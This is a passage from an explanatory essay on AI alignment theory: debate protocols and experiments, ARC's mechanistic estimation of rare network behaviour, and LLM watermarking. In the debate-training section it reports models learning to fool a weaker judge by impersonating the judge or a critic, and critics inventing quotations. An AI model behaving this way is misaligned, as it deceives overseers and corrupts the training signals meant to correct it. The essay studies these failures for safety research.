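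It is unclear how often such arguments would arise in practice. Barnes has since suggested that they may be possible only in particular circumstances, which researchers could learn to identify, because the arguer has to spread the chance of error over many different steps. Doing this is easy with prime factors but may often be hard with other problems.

### Two repairs

Doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, changes the requirements of debate so that an honest debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It treats human judgement as a black box whose answers the debaters predict. The judge can obtain real answers, but this takes human effort.

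One theorem covers any computation of T steps, some of which may require human judgement. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work is proportional to T log T and the judge's to log T, while the number of questions people must answer stays constant as T grows. The judge must be able to question separate copies of a debater that can't coordinate their answers. This is easy with language models, because the same model can be run again without the earlier messages.

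Another theorem covers cases where human raters disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out one study, predicting that three quarters of raters would call its method flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters only that question, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. The honest side wins at least three in five debates, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

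The theorem requires that the final answer not depend too sharply on the individual judgements. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers needed grows in proportion to K². In a computation of T steps, K can be as large as T, and the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. Even with K equal to 1, the constants in the written protocol imply about 20 million human answers to the disputed question. The team's Lean version of the proof has different constants, and a practical version would presumably use a rougher estimate.

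Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out an argument that a patient person could check from beginning to end. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares this to making a programmer document how and why every piece of a program works. This requirement rules out knowledge that has no such explanation, which might include an expert's trained intuition. The paper therefore returns to debates that explore a small part of a large argument, but gives the two sides different jobs.

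In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into several subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it into further subclaims. In every round but the last, Alice's reward depends on predicting how Bob's new estimates will conflict with his previous one. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates in this comparison.

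The same 1,000-step argument can be arranged as three rounds with ten subclaims each. Bob doesn't know where the flaw is, so he gives each of the first ten subclaims a one in ten chance of being false. Alice doesn't know either and will usually pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If Alice hides the flaw again, the error falls to a hundredth in the second round and a thousandth in the third. Alice therefore earns very little, even though Bob never has to find the flaw.

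The main theorem shows that Alice does best by answering correctly. It assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and that the argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance, for some number ρ. With d levels of splitting, an honest Alice then gets an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. For any given Alice, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can limit her average reward to that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she gets right, plus a small error term.

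The usefulness of this depends largely on ρ. If a conclusion rests on ten subclaims and survives the failure of any four, ρ is 2. If all ten must hold, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ^d. With three levels, that is on the order of 8 for the first argument but 1,000 for the proof, which is no better than checking at random. A correct argument can also lose if it is too fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe failure, and suggest that debaters could prove exact mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for the rest.

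The bound on Bob's computation grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims, a factor of about a billion when q is 10, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not how to train one. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in this theorem. It defined stability by conditional probabilities, while the corrected version uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, repaired the proof and joined as authors. Aaronson's alignment grant funded Li, so it has already helped correct a central result in the field. But Irving, a co-author, said in 2026 on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution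 to obfuscated arguments. He expects that any form of scalable oversight could run into them once humans can no longer reliably supervise the systems.

### Experiments with language models

Early experiments mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2023 and 2024, several groups had people or models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate often helped, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage. Some of the benefit had come from debaters quoting evidence. In a 2024 study of weak judges and stronger debaters, the judge usually had the same information as the debaters, and the gains were smaller and more mixed.

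Elasky and colleagues tested a judge whose only disadvantage was being a weaker model. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The researchers scored the judge on a 100-point scale (macro-F1) that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

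| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
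| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. It helped mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the more capable models were also the ones that benefited.

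These models had no training in debate, so they had not learned to exploit the judge. Training is a harder test. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or a critic.

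The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic trained alongside the solver. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. The two-point gain is small, but the lack of a later decline may matter more, because on real tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

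In early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which persuaded the judge, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In the main version they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly. Another group got a worse result in 2026, when the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least for current models and judges.

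People may be better judges of debates than weak models are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with models as judges. Debate improved people's judgements, but the models' results were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Experiments that use a weak model in place of a person may therefore underestimate how well debate works with human judges, although the result might change with a debater trained to exploit them.

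Irving argues that all such experiments are still far from the case that matters. He told 80,000 Hours that current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy drops, whereas people can exchange dozens or hundreds of points. He gave no figures, and the two 2026 experiments that varied the number of turns support him only in part. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues saw no advantage in letting the solver answer the critic when they used the standard judge, but with the weakened judge that third turn improved both the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy. Neither experiment found a drop in accuracy, but both ended after a few turns, so they can't show whether models would lose accuracy in a longer debate.

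In theory, much of debate's power comes from its length. The million-step dispute takes 20 rounds, and the PSPACE result allows the number of turns to grow with the length of the question. Most of the measured benefit so far comes from a single critique, which corresponds to only one "there is" and one "for every". The experiments are good evidence that a capable critic can help a weak judge, but they have barely tested the recursive debates the theorems describe.

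### The statement to be verified

In the million-step example, the judge can settle the final step because someone wrote down the program's rule. Good behaviour has no such rule, which is the difficulty Aaronson raised about IP = PSPACE. The experiments that measure how well debate trains a model have the same advantage as the theorems, because they use mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check against known ones. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without such answers.

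Doubly-efficient debate takes as correct the verdict people would reach if they examined every step, so it repeats any mistakes they would make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the human answers are wrong on some set of questions. If people consistently mistake one kind of dangerous step for a safe one, a debater who correctly objects to such a step will lose.

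## Can a network's behaviour be computed from its weights?

The judge in a debate learns about an AI system only from what the debaters write. A developer also has the system's weights, which determine its response to every input, including ones nobody has tried. Since 2022, ARC, the nonprofit Christiano founded, has been looking for ways to calculate from the weights how often a network will behave in a given way, instead of running it on examples and counting.

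The aim is to find dangerous behaviour that is too rare to show up in testing. Neyman explains the plan in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). A developer first builds a detector, perhaps out of many copies of a trusted model, that labels each output as catastrophic or not. The developer then looks for kinds of input that set the detector off, and trains the system to stop producing such outputs. This requires estimating how often the detector fires on a given kind of input, but if it fires very rarely, random testing will almost never catch it. Testing can't find some failures at all. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of a particular huge number, which no tester can find.

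Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. The chance that all three hold is one in 10^18, so a tester would need about 10^18 random inputs to see one case. Estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results takes only a few million inputs. This method requires knowing how the system works, and in particular that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and multiplying would understate it by a factor of 10^12.

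A capable system might also fool the detector. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) intends to address this by flagging outputs that look safe for an unusual reason. But Winer writes in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. ARC's results so far concern the estimation problem.

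### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often assume independence without proving it. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, like 11 and 13. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If the chance of one number being prime were independent of whether another is, about one number in (ln N)² would begin such a pair, and the expected number of pairs would grow without limit.

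This argument gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs up to a million, but the true number is 8,169. The estimate is too low because every prime above 2 is odd, so the number two above it is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime than a random number. Correcting for this, and for similar effects of 3, 5 and the larger primes, gives about 8,250.

In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Mark Xu tried to make such reasoning systematic in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. To make a heuristic argument, in their sense, one starts with an estimate that treats quantities as unrelated and revises it when someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong.

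The Alignment Research Center gives the example of the logic circuit "(x and y) and (y and z)", where each input is true half the time. A simple method passes only averages from one gate to the next. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the method estimates that the circuit is true one time in 16. The right answer is one in eight, because y appears in both brackets and the circuit is true whenever x, y and z are all true. Pointing out the shared input is enough to correct the estimate.

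### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its programme on the belief that whenever a reasonable estimate fails badly, there is a fairly short explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a similar idea the no-coincidence principle. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs.

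Aaronson describes a version for neural networks, which seem closer to what alignment researchers care about. A network with random weights takes 2n bits and returns n numbers. If n is 10, there are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible inputs. Each of the ten outputs is as likely to be negative as positive, so all ten should be negative on about one input in 1,024, or about 1,024 inputs in total.

Suppose an all-negative output represents a disaster. If the outputs for different inputs were fully independent, the chance that a random network had no disastrous input would be about one in 10^445. Anyone who found such a network would suspect that somebody had designed or trained it that way.

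To prove that a network can cause a disaster, it is enough to show an input that makes it do so. Christiano conjectures that an efficient checker can distinguish every network that has no such input from a random network, if it is given suitable advice of length at most polynomial in the network's size. The checker must accept every safe network when given the right advice, and for 99% of random networks, no advice may make it accept. Because the checker may be wrong about the remaining 1%, the advice doesn't have to prove that a network is safe. It can point to a suspicious pattern without ruling out every exception.

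Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that the rare networks that meet the condition usually do so for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He likes the question anyway, because researchers would learn something new about the prospects for interpretability from either answer.

The question makes sense only for some kinds of network, and Aaronson worked out which with John Dunbar, an undergraduate at Texas. The answer depends on the activation function, the fixed curve through which each unit passes its sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because ReLU's outputs are never negative, any two inputs produce patterns of activity that partly overlap. The overlap grows from layer to layer, until a deep random network gives nearly the same final outputs whatever the input. About one such network in 1,024 would then give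 all-negative outputs for almost every input, and most of the rest would do so for no input. The average is still 1,024 such inputs per network, but a network without any is ordinary and needs no explanation.

Dunbar and Aaronson studied random networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep. They proved that the outputs for any two different inputs quickly become unrelated if and only if the activation function averages zero over a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The S-shaped curve tanh meets this condition. ReLU averages 1/√(2π) (about 0.40), so it meets the condition only if it is shifted down by that amount. The published text of Aaronson's talk gives the shift as 1/√π, which is ReLU's average over a Gaussian with variance 2. Their theorem makes it possible to ask Christiano's question about neural networks, but doesn't answer it.

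### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a goal that made its progress easier to measure. ARC now asks whether an estimate based on a network's weights can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

Averaging a network's outputs over N random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output across inputs. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network design has a mechanistic estimator that can match this error in roughly the time N runs would take, for every setting of the weights and every N. The estimator receives the weights and an explanation of their structure, and the explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights' length.

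In the first version of the principle, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by giving the network a second input, called the context. The explanation can't depend on the context, and the estimator must do well on average over random contexts, so the estimator needs an explanation that helps with many questions about the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. His example is estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2^30, which is about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

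Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds 520 with an even number of factors, for a total score of +40. Sampling would estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the other billion numbers are similar. A mechanistic estimator could start by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. The expected total for the unchecked numbers is then zero, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

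The true average is very close to zero, so the presumption works well here. Winer noted that the first half of this has been proved and that the second half, then unproven, would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was still open when he wrote, but a proof was found with AI in November 2026. It implies that the total score grows about as slowly as it would for independent coin tosses, which is what this estimate requires. If the presumption had been badly wrong, ARC would have expected to find a reason that someone could give to the estimator as advice.

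ARC's argument that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling is informal. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when naive reasoning predicts 50%. Testing about 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that the circuit reuses some inputs, which an explanation could include. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 settings happen to give 1. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can check every setting.

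If there is time to check only 512 settings, the estimator treats each of the rest as an even chance. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The advantage is small because the 1,024 results have no remaining structure for the estimator to use. This is why ARC expects only to match sampling in general. It hopes to do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure.

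An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second program monitors the network's training and builds the explanation in about the same time the training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, which Neyman considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. The explanation could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, since only the estimator has to use it, whereas most other interpretability research aims for explanations that people can understand.

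### Cumulant propagation

ARC's clearest success so far is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, partly funded by UK AISI's Alignment Project, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks. Every layer has n units, and the weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian with variance 2/n. Their algorithms estimate each output's average over random Gaussian inputs. Most earlier theory of wide random networks holds the input fixed and averages over all possible networks, whereas these algorithms work from the weights of one particular network.

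The method, cumulant propagation, carries a statistical summary of the network's activity from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian distribution and are zero when there are none. A version that stops at the second order works as follows:

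1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. Apply the first layer's weights. The mean and variance of each unit's sum follow exactly by arithmetic. Here the mean is 0, and the variance is the total of the unit's squared weights, which is about 2.
3. Apply ReLU. Treat each sum as Gaussian and use an exact formula for the new mean and variance, which come to about 0.56 and 0.68. The covariance between two different units shrinks to roughly a quarter.
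4. Repeat the last two steps for each later layer, then apply the output weights and report the means.

The first hidden layer introduces no error in the means, because its sums are exactly Gaussian. Later layers add up ReLU outputs, so their sums are only approximately Gaussian. The approximation improves with width, because a sum of many nearly independent terms tends towards a Gaussian. Tracking third- and fourth-order cumulants accounts for some of the remaining error. To carry these cumulants through ReLU, Wu and colleagues write ReLU as a series of Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian variables, and organise the resulting terms with diagrams adapted from statistical physics.

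Other researchers had already used simpler versions. Formulas for passing means and variances through a network go back at least to 1999, and several groups had tracked covariances. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order, and working out the size of its errors led them to correct it. The covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, but a unit's own variance stays near 1 at any width. Dropping small terms is therefore safe for pairs of different units but not when the same unit appears twice. Wu and colleagues treat the repeated cases separately and, for odd orders, also track one total from the next order up. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method performed worse than sampling.

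Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε². Each run multiplies by n × n weight matrices, so the time grows as n²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation compresses its tables of higher-order cumulants and takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and an ε² no larger than about 1/n². It covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect that it can be extended. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so the method could still do badly on some individual networks.

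Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion samples to find the right answers. At that width, the best versions of their estimation method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, in some cases with four layers they reached the same error as sampling with under a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With eight layers, the versions that included fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

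A test on rare events is more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last hidden layer so that each unit gave 1 if its sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes a unit's average output the probability that its sum exceeds 3. They allowed cumulant propagation about as many operations as 5,695 random runs would need. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event with a probability below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, or about two in a million. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

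They also used the estimates to train a student network eight units wide to imitate a random teacher 16 units wide, adjusting the student's weights to reduce the estimated error instead of the error on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, probably because the method's accuracy depends on the weights being random, and the student's weights become less so as it learns.

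### Depth and clock time

Depth doesn't make sampling less accurate, but cumulant propagation adds new errors at every layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error grows no faster than (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant, and their measurements roughly fit this. For third-order cumulants, doubling the depth would multiply the squared error by eight. In narrow networks, adding higher orders can make the estimate worse.

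The savings are also measured in arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says its algorithms are often slower than sampling when timed. A small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, and ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware. Better programming might remove this speed disadvantage, but it would not fix the problem with depth.

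In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to do better, in a contest with $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, scores entries mainly by their accuracy within a fixed budget of operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. The rules allow any method, but in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* ARC strongly predicted that the best possible method would use no random sampling.

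The first competitive phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and sampling proved hard to beat. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey posted on the contest's forum, describes a method that tracked every covariance but still did 340 times worse than sampling with the same budget. Another entrant's *Phase 1 Write Up* describes a program that used a mechanistic calculation to improve sampling. The program ran between 6,000 and 8,600 samples through each network and also used cumulant propagation to estimate the average activity at layer 22. The difference between this estimate and the samples' average at that layer showed how unrepresentative the samples were, and the program used it to correct the samples' average at the final layer.

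The networks in the second phase, which ran until 17 October, have a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. They have the same ratio of depth to width as a network with four layers of 256 units, on which ARC's own algorithms beat sampling. If the conjectured scaling is right, these networks should suit mechanistic methods much better than those of the first phase.

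### Trained networks

ARC compares its result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this step to be much harder.

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the higher-order cumulants are small. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so a few high-order cumulants may come to matter a lot, and the estimator would need extra information about which ones to track. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which would also compress them. ARC no longer thinks this idea works in its original form.

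The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) other successes also involve random objects. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. ARC has come closest to handling training with a network that has one very wide hidden layer and trains only the output weights. Even for this network, it did not expect cumulant propagation to work. By late 2025 it had a method for hidden layers vastly wider than the input, but not for more moderate widths.

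Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and turning it into advice. He writes that finding good examples in simple models of computation would be "a huge win" and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

Before it adopted the matching sampling principle, ARC tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from small trained language models. Jacob Hilton, now its vice-president of research, described the work in a talk, *Low probability estimation*. Methods that used the models' internal activity beat naive sampling, but importance sampling did better still. It uses more of the inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for that bias. A mechanistic method for trained networks would have to beat importance sampling to be the best tool available.

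### Can anyone find the explanations?

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that a trained network's weights will always reveal how it behaves. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Winer accepts that analysing weights scrambled this way would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC, which has also studied planted backdoors, proposes to avoid this problem by watching training and recording each new structure as it forms.

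A complete record of training would be enormous, so Neyman asked Aaronson whether a short one could be just as useful. Aaronson thought of a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. A very long number x stands for the training history, and the finished "model" is the remainder when b^x is divided by N, where b is a fixed number and N is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows x can also compute the remainder for c^x, for any other number c, but nobody knows how to do this efficiently from the model alone.

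The remainder when x is divided by (p−1)(q−1) is a short record that would be enough for this task. But nobody knows an efficient way to compute it, or any other short record that would be sufficient, without factoring N. The example would fail if there were a large quantum computer, which could factor N. It doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, because neither sampling nor an estimator can work out c^x from the model. It suggests that a short, useful record of training might exist but be infeasible to produce.

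David Matolcsi, who did theoretical research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. He doubts that every surprising fact has a short explanation. His most worrying case is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. He wrote that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but that ARC had looked for a simple argument and found none. That committed ARC to the view that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed a simple reason for it.

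Matolcsi worries most about facts that a model learns from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the model explains why, because the reason lies in the outside world. An explanation of the model has to assume such facts. But if it can also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, it can't be used to tell whether the model is only pretending.

He also sees a danger in explaining too much. A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning a theory that connects the two. A program that searched for the best explanation of the model's behaviour could then use up its whole budget rediscovering gravity. A practical difficulty is that ARC will have missed the start of training if a company keeps building on a base model it trained years earlier.

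ARC has since changed its position on learned facts. In 2026 one of its researchers replied that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, such as how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen. It accepts unexplained facts only about data from outside the system, and prefers them to be simple. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple in this sense, because it takes up a tiny part of a model. The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would treat it as a basic fact about the data. ARC no longer expects to need rules about which behaviours to explain first. The explanation should cover whatever structure the model has learned, and the estimator can use its own computing time for the unstructured details.

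Winer adds that training may have shaped a model to look good to people, or even to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. He therefore considers it safe to learn about the data from samples, as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic. This is a reasonable answer to Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, but it depends on being able to explain trained networks, which ARC has not managed. ARC has also conceded to Matolcsi that any realistic use in alignment must deal with facts learned from data, and it has spent little time on that problem.

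Matolcsi thinks the full plan has about zero chance of working, although the research may produce a useful technique. He recalls that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives about 10% in *Returning to ARC*. He divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less likely than not.

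Christiano thinks the work is worthwhile even at those odds, because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He wants a different approach to be ready if that happens. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

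## What did cryptographers contribute?

Cryptographic tools led to a working prototype of a watermark within months of Aaronson's arrival at OpenAI. A watermark is a statistical signal placed in a model's output that the holder of a secret key can detect. Academic cryptographers have since taken the theory much further. Some also study backdoors, which raise a question closer to alignment, namely whether anyone can tell from a finished model if it contains hidden behaviour.

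### Aaronson's watermark

Aaronson told Filan that he spent the summer of 2022 looking for anything a theorist could contribute to AI safety. He got the idea of making machine-written text identifiable partly from trolls who impersonated other people on his blog. Impersonation, mass propaganda and cheating on term papers all depend on hiding that a machine wrote the text.

He considered two simpler approaches. A company could log everything its model writes and check texts against the log, but the results might reveal what other customers had used the model for. It could also train a second model to recognise machine-written text. Early detectors misclassified Shakespeare and parts of the Bible as AI output, and detection gets harder as models write more like people.

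A watermark instead changes how the program running the model picks each token. At every step the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's method keeps the probabilities and replaces only the source of randomness. For each candidate token i, a pseudorandom function with a secret key takes the last few tokens and i, and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the probability the model gave token i.

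Suppose the model gives "hill" a probability of 0.75 and "slope" 0.25, and the function returns 0.6 for "hill" and 0.9 for "slope". The value for "hill" is 0.6^(4/3), or about 0.51, and for "slope" it is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, so the program writes "slope". With 0.6 for "hill", the program writes "slope" only if the function returns more than about 0.84 for it.

This rule picks each token with the probability the model assigns to it. If r_i is uniformly random, the chance that r_i^(1/p_i) falls below y is y^(p_i), so the probability density at y is p_i·y^(p_i−1). The chance that all the other tokens fall below y is y^(1−p_i), because their probabilities add up to 1−p_i. The product of the two is p_i for every y between 0 and 1, so the rule picks token i with probability p_i. A reader without the key would have to break the pseudorandom function to notice anything unusual in a single response.

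The detector has the key and the text but not the prompt, so it can't compute the model's probabilities. It can still recompute r for every token in the text. The r values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in ordinary text but tend to be high in watermarked text, because the watermark favors tokens with high r. The detector scores the text by adding up −ln(1−r) over all its tokens. A token with r = 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with r = 0.99 adds about 4.6.

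For ordinary text, the chance that one token adds more than t is e^(−t), which gives an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the model always has two equally likely tokens to choose from, the program picks the one with the larger r, so the watermarked text gets the larger of two such random amounts. Both exceed t with probability e^(−2t), so the smaller one averages 1/2. Their sum averages 2, so the larger one averages 1.5.

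Over 64 tokens, ordinary text therefore scores 64 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Watermarked text averages 96, which is four standard deviations higher. With 256 tokens and a cut-off halfway between the two averages, the detector would wrongly flag about one ordinary text in 10,000 and miss a similar share of watermarked texts.

Text without randomness, such as Aaronson's example of a list of the first 200 prime numbers, cannot carry the watermark. If only one token is possible, the program has to pick it whatever its r is, so the r values look the same as in unwatermarked text. Nearly predictable text can carry the watermark but must be much longer. If the model always gave one token a 99% probability and another 1%, the same gap of four standard deviations would take about 6,900 tokens instead of 64.

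Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows like (1/δ²)·log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are) and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the number of tokens needed, while reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles it.

The mark also survives small edits. In OpenAI's prototype, which the engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built, each r depended on five consecutive tokens, so changing one token affected at most five terms of the sum. A longer window would make the pattern harder to notice but easier to destroy by editing.

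### Undetectable marks and their limits

When someone asks the same question many times, Aaronson's rule picks the same next token whenever the recent tokens and probabilities are the same, while an unmarked model would vary. To address this, he suggested mixing in some true randomness, which would weaken the signal.

Miranda Christ, Or Zamir and Sam Gunn, a former undergraduate of Aaronson's, set a stricter standard. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient user without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original, even after many queries. In their scheme, as *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes it, the model writes normally until its text contains enough randomness, and the program then uses that stretch to generate the later choices. Two responses are very unlikely to begin with the same random stretch, so no pattern repeats. In 2024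 the scheme had not been tested experimentally, and slow generation seemed likely to limit its use.

The guarantee requires only that one-way functions exist. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) restates how much randomness it needs: a stretch of ℓ tokens must contain at least (8/ln 2)·λ·√ℓ bits of entropy, where a larger λ means a smaller chance of failure. At one bit per token, that is about 133λ² tokens, or 13,000 even when λ is only 10. The guarantee holds at this length, which is far longer than a term paper, but shorter texts may work in practice.

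In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) made undetectable watermarks much more robust to edits. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols change. Redundancy normally creates visible patterns, but their codewords look random to anyone without the key. In the simplest version, each token is a single bit. The program draws a fresh codeword for each response and uses it in place of random bits, so that each bit of text tends to match the corresponding bit of the codeword. The detector treats the text as a damaged copy of a codeword and tries to decode it.

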